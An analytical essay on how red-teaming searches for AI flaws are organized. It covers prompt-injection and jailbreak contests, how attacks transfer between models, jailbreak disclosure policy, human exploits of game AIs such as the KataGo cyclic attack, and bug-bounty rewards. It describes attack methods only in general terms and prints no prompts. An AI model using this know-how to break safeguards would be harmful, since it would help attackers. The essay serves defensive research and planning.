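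People may still be useful for finding new kinds of attack. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a novel class of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. Contestants in the agent challenge had already used something very similar in the spring of 2025, and the organizers listed it among the most common strategies, though GPT-Red may have found it independently. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside red-teaming alongside GPT-Red.

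Gray Swan is also trying to find more skilled people. On October 20, 2026, it relaunched its platform with a $300,000 contest in indirect prompt injection, which its *Latest News* page describes as a way to find the next generation of AI red-teamers. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsor the contest, which has new scenarios each week through November 2. The new platform has challenges for beginners and a way for top performers to join paid testing work.

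Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack frontier models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The platform's online community has stayed at about 15,000, but Fredrikson says it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people engaged. If the skilled group is shrinking while the community stays the same size, the top 50 should account for a larger share of breaks than the 88 percent in the earlier arena. Gray Swan could check this by publishing the new contest's results by participant and counting distinct strategies separately from breaks.

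## Teams and shared information

More than 500 people took part in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, and between them they broke every scenario in the comparison with the automated search. They competed against one another, though, and the organizers combined their results afterward. This section uses "pool" for people who search separately and have their findings combined by someone else, and "team" for people who talk to one another while they search. A developer that hires ten testers can organize them either way for about the same wages, so it needs to know which arrangement finds more flaws.

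### What talking adds and costs

Talking lets people divide the work. Suppose a program has 100 modules and each of ten testers has time to read ten. If they choose independently at random, they will read about 65 different modules between them, whereas splitting the list would let them read all 100. Duplicated reading has some value because a second reader may notice something the first one missed, but testers need to coordinate to decide which modules should get a second reader.

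Testers who share information can also combine partial discoveries. Suppose an attack needs two unrelated tricks, and each tester has a 10 percent chance of discovering each one. If ten testers work separately, the chance that at least one of them discovers both is about 10 percent. If they share their findings, the chance that the group has both is about 42 percent, though somebody must still realize that the two tricks fit together.

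Sharing finds also reduces duplicated effort. In the 1,110-flaw example, ten people who each search for 100 hours find about 205 flaws counting duplicates, but only 83 distinct ones. If confirming and writing up a flaw takes another two hours, announcing each find immediately saves up to 244 hours. The team finds more flaws only if it spends those hours searching, because in the rate model knowing about one flaw doesn't help anyone find another.

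Conversation takes time too. If every pair of testers talks for half an hour a week, each member of a ten-person team spends 4.5 hours talking, or 11 percent of a 40-hour week. In a team of 30, it is 36 percent. Shared notes take less time. Convergence is probably a more serious problem than lost time. If one member reports a promising idea and the others drop their own to work on it, the team has the blind spots of one person, regardless of its size.

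### Brainstorming experiments

Psychologists have compared pools with teams since the 1950s, using brainstorming tasks in which people try to think of as many ideas as they can. Researchers ask some people to work together and others to work alone, then combine the lists of those who worked alone and remove duplicates. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, reviewed 22 such experiments. The pooled individuals produced more ideas than the teams in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

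Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why groups do worse. Most of the loss came from taking turns to speak, which they call production blocking. Only a small part came from members leaving the work to others or fearing being judged. When people in separate rooms had to wait for a signal light before speaking, they produced about half as many ideas as people who could speak whenever they liked, even when those waiting couldn't hear anyone else.

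Testers looking for flaws mostly avoid production blocking because they work at their own keyboards. In *Computer Brainstorms*, Dennis and Valacich (1993) had people type their ideas simultaneously and read one another's on a screen. Groups of 12 produced more ideas than 12 people working alone, with their ideas pooled, and groups of six did about as well as six people working alone.

Searching for flaws also differs from brainstorming because an attack has to work, while a brainstormer's idea counts as soon as it is spoken. Testers can therefore learn about the target from a teammate's results. Brainstorming scores also give no special credit for combining two partial ideas. For both reasons, the experiments probably overstate how much testers lose by talking to each other. They are still a good argument against gathering ten testers in a meeting room to think up attacks.

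### Build It, Break It, Fix It

The best evidence on team size in a real search for flaws comes from programming contests. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2015 contests, in which teams wrote programs and then attacked one another's. One task was a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system, and the other was a cash machine that communicates with a bank. Most contestants had just completed an online cybersecurity course. In the attack phase, which lasted about two weeks, 108 teams of one to six people read the source code of the competing programs and submitted test cases that exposed bugs. Software checked the test cases. A security breach usually earned four times as many points as an ordinary error.

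Ruef and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much each characteristic of a team adds to its result when the others stay the same. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the paper, added a third contest, for a total of 141 teams. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect and a dash marks a characteristic left out of the final model.

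| Characteristic of the team | Points, 108 teams | Security bugs, 108 teams | Points, 141 teams | Security bugs, 141 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each additional member | +430* | +1.2* | +387* | +1.2* |
| Had built a qualifying program | +1,534 | +5.4* | +1,260 | +4.0* |
| Each year of coding experience | +99 | – | +88 | – |
| All members know C or C++, compared with none | −1,591 | – | −1,358 | – |

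Team size is the only team characteristic with a significant effect in all four models. Experience narrowly missed significance in the two models of points. The surprising negative effect of knowing C comes from a handful of teams that did unusually well without knowing it, too few to support a firm conclusion. The number of programming languages the members knew dropped out of every model of attacking.

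Ruef and colleagues explain the effect of team size by saying that auditing code is easy to divide among people, while building a program takes more coordination. In the 2015 data, larger teams did not build better programs. The contrast between auditing and building is weaker in the extended data, where each additional builder was associated with about 30 percent lower odds that a team's program contained a known security bug, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

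An additional member's 1.2 extra security bugs, worth 100 points or less apiece, account for at most about 120 of the 430 extra points, so the rest must have come mainly from ordinary errors. Having built a qualifying program was associated with finding as many additional security bugs as having three or four more members was. Builders had already spent two weeks learning how such a program can go wrong. This fits the idea that learning a target takes up much of the work, although people who can build a working program may also be better at finding bugs.

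The regressions don't give a scaling exponent. They assume that the fifth member adds as many bugs as the second, so the exponent depends on how many bugs a lone searcher finds. If one person finds 1.2, five people find five times as many, and the exponent is 1. If one person finds 6, five people find 10.8, and the exponent is below 0.4. The margin of error is also wide, with a 95 percent interval of 0.35 to 2.04 security bugs per additional member in the larger data set.

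The contest was also unusually easy to divide. About 100 programs qualified in 2015, so teammates could take different ones, and limits on the number of reports per program encouraged this. Ten people attacking one language model have no such list to divide. Since people chose their own teammates and nobody recorded their hours, larger teams may have had more motivated members or put in more work. Parker and colleagues' models explain only 15 percent of the variation in points and 20 percent of the variation in security bugs. Ruef and colleagues say that their models show correlation, not causation.

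None of this evidence compares a team of three with three people who work separately and have their findings combined. An analyst could make that comparison from the contest records by grouping one-person teams at random into imaginary teams of three, removing duplicate reports, and comparing the results with those of real teams of three. Duplicates are hard to identify, however, because organizers treated two reports as the same bug when a single repair fixed both, and many builders never repaired anything. In the first contest, repairs covered less than a quarter of the accepted reports. Each repair resolved six reports on average, so attackers were duplicating a lot of work. The scoring discouraged rival teams from coordinating to avoid this, because teams that found the same bug had to split the points for it.

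### What CTF scoreboards measure

CTF scoreboards cover far more teams, but analyses of them tend to focus on when a team solved a problem and ignore how many people worked on it. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analyze a ten-day AI red-teaming contest with 217 active entrants, whom they describe sometimes as players and sometimes as teams. The median time to a first solve was 13.6 hours from the start of the contest, but only 19 minutes from when the entrant first opened a problem. Most of the 13.6 hours therefore passed before the entrant had started, and using it to measure effort would overstate the work about fortyfold.

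Time can also be an unreliable measure of effort within a single contest. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) reports on six teams in a 48-hour contest about industrial control systems. Hours played and points scored had a correlation of 0.97, but only after the researchers removed one team, which had earned full marks in 4 hours. The other team with full marks took 44 hours. With all six teams included, the correlation is roughly zero. The hours run from a team's first solution to its last, so they leave out the time before the first solution and don't account for how many people were working.

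*Cybench* (2024), a set of CTF problems for testing language models, rates difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest team took. That time depends on who entered. Ten times as many equally good teams could cut it to as little as a tenth, as in any parallel search, even though the problems are no easier. For one contest, the researchers had to estimate first solve times from the eight teams that solved every problem, so they would have missed a faster solution by any other team.

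Even a scoreboard with team sizes would be hard to interpret. Successful teams attract strong players, so a large team may do well because of its members' skill rather than its size. Some contests set no limit on team size, and a long roster may include people who never played. Organizers also divide the work into separate problems that they know can be solved, which makes adding people more useful than it would be against a real system. Scores are also capped. In Bozdemir and colleagues' contest, 72 entrants solved all 11 problems, so the number solved can't distinguish among the top third.

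AI has since made the number of people on a team even less informative. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour university contest with 95 participants and 17 new problems. They also ran four AI agent programs, each with three versions of the model Claude, on the same problems. The best combination of program and model scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second. It cost $96 and took about a fifth of the human teams' cumulative running time.

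The human teams also used AI, and they handed larger parts of the work to an assistant as the contest went on. Tang and colleagues found that poor instructions from people often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. Eight of the ten highest-scoring individuals had attended two or fewer such contests before. A team's score now partly depends on which models it used, how much it spent on them and how well it directed them, and one person running several agents may do more searching than a team of five without any. Organizers could keep team size meaningful by publishing each team's spending on AI alongside its membership. Teams of people and agents might do best, since some of the problems that were hard for people were easy for the agents, and vice versa.

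### What one team's attack tells the others

When someone publishes an attack, later searchers don't have to invent it themselves, but defenders can block it if they know how. The contest data that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed give some idea of how well an attack on one model works against others. The researchers tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 contest models and two others.

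| Attacks that had beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | – | 44–81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat the most robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but few attacks transferred in the other direction. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but a simpler explanation also fits. If attacks differ mainly in strength and models differ mainly in resistance, an attack strong enough to beat the most robust model will tend to beat the rest, even if the models share no particular flaw. Contestants also adapted successful attacks from one model to another, so some of the attacks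 that beat Opus may have begun as attacks on weaker models.

The result for Gemini 3 Pro avoids this second problem. The model wasn't in the contest, so nobody could have tuned an attack to it there, yet 16 percent of the collection worked on it. A searcher who had the collection would have started with over 400 working attacks. Many would be variations on the same few ideas, but that is still a large head start over someone starting with none.

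The organizers released only 95 attacks to the public, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but other searchers learn the least from these attacks. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and the UK and US government institutes received all the attacks. A company with a weaker closed model therefore doesn't get the attacks that worked on Opus, although those are the most likely to work on its own model.

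### The dispute over disclosing jailbreaks

Software researchers have long compromised between secrecy and publication by telling the maker about a flaw, waiting while the maker repairs it, and then publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI developers should adopt a similar practice. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training program, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

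They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a formal route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, that route is a bounty program whose participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreements don't clearly allow participants to tell another developer about a jailbreak that also works on its models. In effect, the agreements keep the searchers working separately, and each developer may have to pay for the same discovery again. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

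Anthropic has since opened a program for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. The program pays nothing, but it requires no such agreement, and researchers may notify other affected companies and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar programs for other risks and, eventually, an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify every affected developer at once, and allow publication after developers have had time to make repairs. Their example is CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

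According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google considers disclosure programs the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. This is the most important disagreement, because the case for eventual publication depends on repairs that work. If a developer can block an attack and its close variations within weeks, a short period of secrecy protects the public, and publication afterward mainly helps honest searchers. But publication helps attackers for as long as the underlying weakness lasts, which could be years. Developers could provide evidence by reporting how long they took to respond to each jailbreak and how often new variations still worked afterward.

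Keeping individual jailbreaks secret may not slow attackers much if the techniques behind them are already public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, published techniques. But the case for notifying other developers privately is stronger than the case for publication, because private notice gives attackers little and the transfer results suggest that an attack on one company's best model will often work on another's.

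### Instructions and formats

Organizers also share information with testers before the search starts, through their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and the rest were automated. Among the human exercises that could be classified by format, people worked individually in 14 and in teams in five. One of the team exercises used 12 groups of three to five people. The review doesn't compare how much the two formats found, and such a comparison would mean little because the exercises differ so much in targets, expertise and duration (from 30 minutes to two weeks).

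Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions, using a language model as the attacker. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, then used the resulting 45 versions to attack five models. In total, 20,812 attacks gave usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
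| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / with a specific case | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The comparison between levels of detail is the most reliable because the experiment assigned them deliberately, and the difference was small. Whether the instructions included examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, and those originals differed in many other ways. People may also respond differently from a model. A higher success rate doesn't mean more distinct flaws. Examples might help testers succeed by encouraging them all to copy the same approach, even if they never talk to each other. An organizer could reduce this risk by giving different testers different examples.

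An organizer could test solo and team formats directly by randomly assigning 120 testers to work alone, in teams of four, or alone for the first half of the time and in teams of four for the second. Everyone would have the same target, hours, instructions and AI tools. The organizer would then compare the distinct flaws each team found with those found by four people drawn at random from the solitary group. Until someone runs this experiment, starting alone and then joining a team looks like the best choice, because people settle on their own ideas before hearing anyone else's and can still combine partial finds later.

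## Organized preparation against game-playing programs

Nobody has run that trial, but strong players have spent decades preparing to beat computer programs. Games are a cleaner test of preparation than bounties or jailbreak contests. The rules determine who won, so no judge can misgrade an attack. The program can stay the same between games, so if the same people start winning, they have probably learned something. The moves are also recorded, so anyone can check whether a later win repeats an earlier idea.

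### Two champions against chess programs

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played IBM's Deep Blue in February 1996 and lost the first game. Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reports that he studied the program's play, found weaknesses in it, and won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two.

IBM's team worked in secret for over a year on the version of Deep Blue that played the rematch in May 1997. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin tested it full-time from August 1996, and several other grandmasters, including Miguel Illescas, helped. Outsiders knew only that IBM had rebuilt the chess chips and hired Benjamin, so Kasparov prepared for a typical chess program. He planned to play slowly, avoid early fights and wait for positional mistakes. This worked in the first game but, by his own account, never again. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

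The program also changed during the match. According to the Wikipedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, the rules let IBM modify it between games, and the developers did so to fix weaknesses the games had revealed. Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch and for the logs of ten Deep Blue games in advance, but IBM, which had dismantled the machine, refused.

Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000, got much better access to ChessBase's program Deep Fritz. *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions* (Laight, 2001) reproduces the match officials' account of the conditions. In the first week of August 2001, the officials sent a copy of the program to Kramnik's assistant, Illescas, who had helped IBM test Deep Blue, and promised the final version in September. The September 11 attacks then delayed the match until October 2002, so Kramnik had over a year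 to prepare, though perhaps on an older version than the one in the match. According to ChessBase, he also spent a week in Germany practicing against the program.

| | Kasparov, 1997 | Kramnik, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Deep Blue | Deep Fritz |
| Access beforehand | None to the new version | A copy of the program |
| Changes allowed between games | Any part of the program | Choice of prepared openings, plus up to ten half-moves of new opening analysis |
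| Result | Lost 2½–3½ | Drew 4–4 |

The Bahrain conditions are those announced in 2001. A writer on Kasparov's website had asked what would stop Kramnik from finding hundreds of winning games at home and replaying eight of them. The officials answered that ChessBase could choose a different opening each time, so a memorized win would work at most once. Changing the opening is a weaker defense against a general style of play, which is what Kramnik used to win the second and third games. He made conservative moves toward a long-term advantage that the program didn't recognize.

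The results are poor evidence that access helped. Kasparov scored 42 percent and Kramnik 50 percent, but they played only 14 games in total, against different programs. Schaeffer and Plaat also attribute Kasparov's loss to his unfamiliar openings and his refusal to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than commercial programs. Both champions also lost games through their own mistakes. Kasparov resigned the second game in a drawn position and made a well-known opening blunder in the sixth, while Kramnik blundered in the fifth game of his match. When Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in 2006, the program won 4–2, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). By then, the programs' gain in strength probably outweighed the benefit of preparation.

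### Arimaa's yearly challenge

Arimaa's inventors designed the board game to be easy for people and hard for computers. From 2004, its organizers offered at least $10,000 for a program that could beat three selected players, in at least three games each, on ordinary hardware. In later years, people could play the leading programs in a screening round before the match, so the selected players did not face an unknown opponent.

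People won every Arimaa prize match against programs from 2004 to 2014. They won 82 of the 97 games, according to results on the official Arimaa page. Their share of wins fell from 90 percent through 2009 to 78 percent over the next five years. In April 2015, a program called Sharp won the prize by beating the human defenders 7–2. Its author, David Wu, later created the Go program KataGo.

People had been able to practice against Sharp too, but it won 28 of its 30 screening games. The earlier results don't show how much practice had helped, because the human players may have been better than the programs anyway. The 2015 result shows that advance access is not enough when the program is strong and people find no weakness they can exploit repeatedly.

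### Dota 2 and the distribution of wins

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base, though some tournaments include one-on-one play. OpenAI built a one-on-one program in 2017 and tested it against professionals in August. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists 27 games against six professionals, not counting three on an older version, and the professionals won one. Pajkatt, who won that game, had bought an item unusually early, and OpenAI added that purchase to the program's training.

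Another professional, Sumail, lost all six games against the newest version and called it unbeatable, then won two of three against a version one day older. The newer version's extra day of training may explain the difference, or Sumail may have learned from the six losses. Playing a single fixed version would have ruled out the first explanation.

OpenAI then invited the public to beat the program by any means possible. In more than 1,000 games, players found three kinds of successful exploit. One was to make the computer-controlled soldiers chase the player around the map until the program's tower fell. Another was to buy items that gave an early advantage in speed. The third took considerable skill with one hero's attacks. The program had beaten almost every professional, but the public played far more games and had no reason to play normally, so their wins don't show that a crowd is better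 than a group of experts.

In April 2019, OpenAI repeated the exercise with OpenAI Five, a program for the five-on-five game that had just beaten the world champions. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the aim of the four-day public Arena was to find out whether creative play could consistently exploit it. The program won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4 percent. Packt Hub notes that people had abandoned 3,140 of those games. Without them the rate is 99.0 percent. (GamesBeat gives the smaller number of wins, 4,075, with the higher percentage.)

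The 42 human wins were concentrated in a few teams. One team won ten games in a row, and three other teams won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). These four teams therefore had at least 19 of the wins, or 45 percent. Teams that won at least once had a win rate of 24 percent, according to GamesBeat. If that rate pools their games, those teams played about 175 games, and humans lost the other 7,000 or so.

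Luck can't explain the longest streak, because even a team with a 24 percent chance of winning each game would win ten in a row less than once in a million tries. According to ONE Esports, the team with that streak used split-pushing in every game, meaning its players attacked different parts of the map instead of gathering for a fight. The team probably made one discovery and used it ten times, much as one template produced dozens of breaks in the jailbreak contests.

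Human wins did not become common by the end of the weekend, which suggests that other teams couldn't easily copy the strategy. Perhaps the winners kept the method to themselves, or others heard about it but couldn't coordinate five players well enough to use it. Sorting the 42 wins by time and strategy would help distinguish these explanations, because similar wins soon after the first one would mean the method had spread.

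The Arena also shows that a large crowd can make only a shallow search for weaknesses. OpenAI counted 30,937 players, who played for a total of 10.7 years, or about three hours each. More than four-fifths of the games were cooperative, with people playing alongside the program instead of against it. A team that left after one or two losses had hardly begun to search.

The average win rate was also a poor guide to the worst case, since a program that beats nearly everyone can still lose repeatedly to a team that knows how to beat it. More recent, smaller systems have the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people playing a fighting game against trained agents could beat them fairly consistently with simple strategies, such as defending and timing low kicks well.

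### How one weakness in KataGo became usable by people

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo is a freely available program that plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how an 11-person team trained another program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program played against a copy of KataGo that didn't change during training. The researchers could see which moves KataGo's network favored in any position, but not the network's internal values.

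The first weakness the attacking program found was that KataGo could be tricked into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training the attacking program took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The trick worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. The team blocked it with a simple rule and searched for weaknesses again.

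The second search took 2,223 GPU-days, equal to 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo and 109 times that used in the first search. It found what the team calls the cyclic attack, in which the attacking program lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before it loses the ring. The second search took more compute partly because the attack also had to work when KataGo looked far ahead. When KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, already enough to play well beyond human strength, the attack won 97 percent of 1,000 games. At ten million positions per move, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.

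The attacking program is otherwise so weak at Go that amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine then won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would be virtually certain to beat any opponent.

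People also used the attack against other programs more successfully than the attacking program did. Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Human players have used the attack to beat both, as well as two other strong programs. A person who understands the attack can adapt to unexpected moves, while the attacking program kept predicting the moves KataGo would have made.

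The discovery therefore took a lot of computing, but using it again took very little. Averaged over the roughly 970 wins in the 1,000-game test, the search took about 55 hours of graphics-processor time per win, and every later win lowers that average. Pelrine needed the game records and some study, but none of the computing.

### Three attempts at repair

Defenders also benefit once a weakness is known. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. After some months, KataGo beat the original attacking program in 94 percent of 2,000 games even without looking ahead, according to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacking program for another 1,155 GPU-days. Using a slightly different version of the same attack, it won 47 percent of games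 against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on cyclic positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

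| Repair | New attack | Attack's win rate | Attack's computing, relative to the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic attack | Up to 92% | 8% |
| Practice on cyclic positions | A new trick involving a "gift" of two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic attack from the final round | Up to 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained cyclic attack | 81% | Under 5% |
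| Different type of network | Retrained cyclic attack | 78% | – |

None of the repairs stopped the attacks, though the first two made them harder. The separately trained attack won 81 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined about 4,000. The original attack had won 97 percent against the unrepaired KataGo at about 4,000 positions. The strongest attack on the network after nine rounds still won 42 percent at over 65,000 positions per move, so more search reduced the risk but did not remove it.

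Tseng and colleagues found that blocking a known attack takes much less computing than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenses. The attacker's share in the table looks small because the defended program's total includes KataGo's original training. A developer can block a known attack with relatively little computing, but has to search again to find others.

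Most of the new attacks were versions of the old one, with rings and inner groups of different sizes and shapes. The differences are subtle to a human player, who can defend against all of them with one piece of advice, but KataGo had to learn each version separately. The number of flaws the researchers found depends on whether one counts the idea or the repairs it requires, as with the strategies in the jailbreak contests. A human expert reproduced several of the new attacks by hand, so people could still exploit the weakness after the repairs.

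Defenders could find more weaknesses before release if searches took less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations a game-playing agent handles badly. MADRID doesn't first train an opponent, which was the step that took the most computation in the Go attacks. However, a list of these situations is less useful than a strategy that forces the program into them.

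### A head start without a known weakness

In July 2026, the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

After losing the first game badly, Shin changed plans and chose an opening for the second that settled much of the board early. This left KataGo less room to catch up, and Shin won by 4½ points. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin won the last game by 11½ points in a contest over territory with no fierce fighting. Shin prepared to protect a lead, and nothing in these accounts suggests a cyclic attack.

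Pelrine defeated KataGo years before Shin, whom PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls the first human to do so. Comparing the two cases shows roughly how much knowing a weakness helps. Shin, the world's best player, needed a two-stone start to win by good play, while Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and still win by exploiting a weakness. The gap is very large, though it can't be measured exactly because the conditions differed and KataGo had been trained against cyclic attacks in the meantime.

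### What a fixed copy is worth

Wang and colleagues could test their ideas against a fixed program as often as their resources allowed, whereas Kasparov could test his only during the match, against a program that IBM could change overnight.

Suppose that finding a weakness takes 200 practice games on average. Someone with a copy of the program can play those games in a few weeks and use what they learn in every game of the match. Someone without a copy who plays eight match games has about a 4 percent chance of finding the weakness, and will have few games left to use it. Twenty-five people playing eight games each could substitute for the copy, but only if they shared everything and the developer changed nothing in the meantime. All 25 would also have to learn how the program plays.

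In this example, one person's access is worth as much as 24 additional people. The real cases also suggest that access can make up for a smaller team. Wang and colleagues, 11 researchers with a copy of KataGo, found a far more reliable way to win than the Arena's tens of thousands of players did. But the cases differ in too many other ways to measure the effect of access. For example, Wang and colleagues also had a great deal of computing power and attacked a different game.

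Access alone was not enough, either. Anyone could download KataGo from 2019 onward, and many professionals and enthusiasts practiced with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before them. Wu had already noticed that Go programs misjudge rings of stones. But most users wanted to improve their own play, so they had little reason to try the odd moves that lead to such positions. Wang and colleagues succeeded because they had a fixed copy of KataGo and a search designed to find failures, which could learn from every game.

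### How far language models resemble games

The Go case is better evidence about how people reuse an attack than about how they discover one. A computer search found the cyclic attack, and people learned it afterward. A developer therefore can't use the case to estimate how many human testers would have found the same weakness, or how long they would have taken.

A Go program should also be easier to defend than a language model. Tseng and colleagues point out that a Go player has a limited set of legal moves, and that making a program harder to exploit involves no trade-off in principle. A language model accepts almost any text, and making it refuse more requests also makes it less useful. If repairs keep failing in Go, developers should not expect a few rounds of training on known jailbreaks to be enough to protect a language model.

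The developer of a hosted model, however, can deny attackers a fixed copy. It can watch for repeated attacks, close accounts and update its safeguards while attackers are still learning. KataGo had none of these defenses during the attacks, though Tseng and colleagues suggest similar ones for Go. The developer can still give its own testers a frozen copy and unlimited attempts, which gives them an advantage over outsiders. That advantage disappears when the developer publishes the model's weights, because attackers then have a fixed copy and nobody can monitor how they use it.

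Reusing an attack probably takes less effort with language models than with Go programs. Pelrine needed skill at Go to carry out the cyclic attack, but anyone can paste in a jailbreak that someone else has written. But exact wording is easier to block than a general idea, so a copied jailbreak may stop working while its method still works. Few of the injection contest's attacks on weaker models worked on the strongest one, so attacks on language models also don't always transfer as well as the cyclic attack did.

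A low success rate can also matter less when attacking a language model than when playing Go. A Go attack that wins 4 percent of games is a failure because its user loses the other 96 percent, but someone attacking a language model may need only one success and lose almost nothing when an attempt fails.

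## What a reward buys

A developer can assign its own testers to a frozen copy of a model, but it has to persuade outsiders to look for flaws. A higher reward can attract new people, keep existing participants from leaving, and make harder flaws worth their time. Telling these effects apart requires records of who found what before and after an organization changed its rewards, which Google has.

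### Google's 2024 increase

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty program, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important systems stayed about the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after, counting only distinct vulnerabilities that Google's engineers had confirmed. It uses two other Google programs, which kept their old reward tables, as a comparison.

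The table gives the elasticity, the percentage change in finds divided by the percentage change in average payment. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the payment brings about 20 percent more finds. The monthly counts and payment change in the first row are estimates based on the study's other figures.

| Vulnerabilities | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
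|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 35 | About 48 | About +180% | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 | +128% | 2.2 (0.7–9.0) |
| Flaws in the most sensitive systems | 0.33 | 3.33 | +124% | 7.2 (2.2–32.4) |

The overall rise of 37 percent may not be due to the rewards. A regression testing for a jump in July 2024 estimates 13 more finds a month, but the margin of error includes zero. The rise also disappears when the researchers leave out Google's cloud products, which had accounted for about 40 percent of the program's bugs. Google launched a separate cloud program that October, and the publicity may have brought in reports. But a large grant in December drew some of the best searchers away from the main program, which could have hidden a real increase.

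The evidence for the most sensitive systems is stronger because that increase holds up under both checks, but the numbers are small, with about six finds in 18 months and then 20 in the next six months. Severity, the third measure of quality, barely changed, with an elasticity of only 0.26 for flaws of high or critical severity.

Average payments are also an imperfect measure of price. They rose by 76 percent in the two comparison programs even though the reward tables hadn't changed, so they must depend partly on which flaws people happen to find. The posted maximum rose by 222 percent, and using it instead would lower the elasticity for the most sensitive systems from 7.2 to about 4, which is still a strong response.

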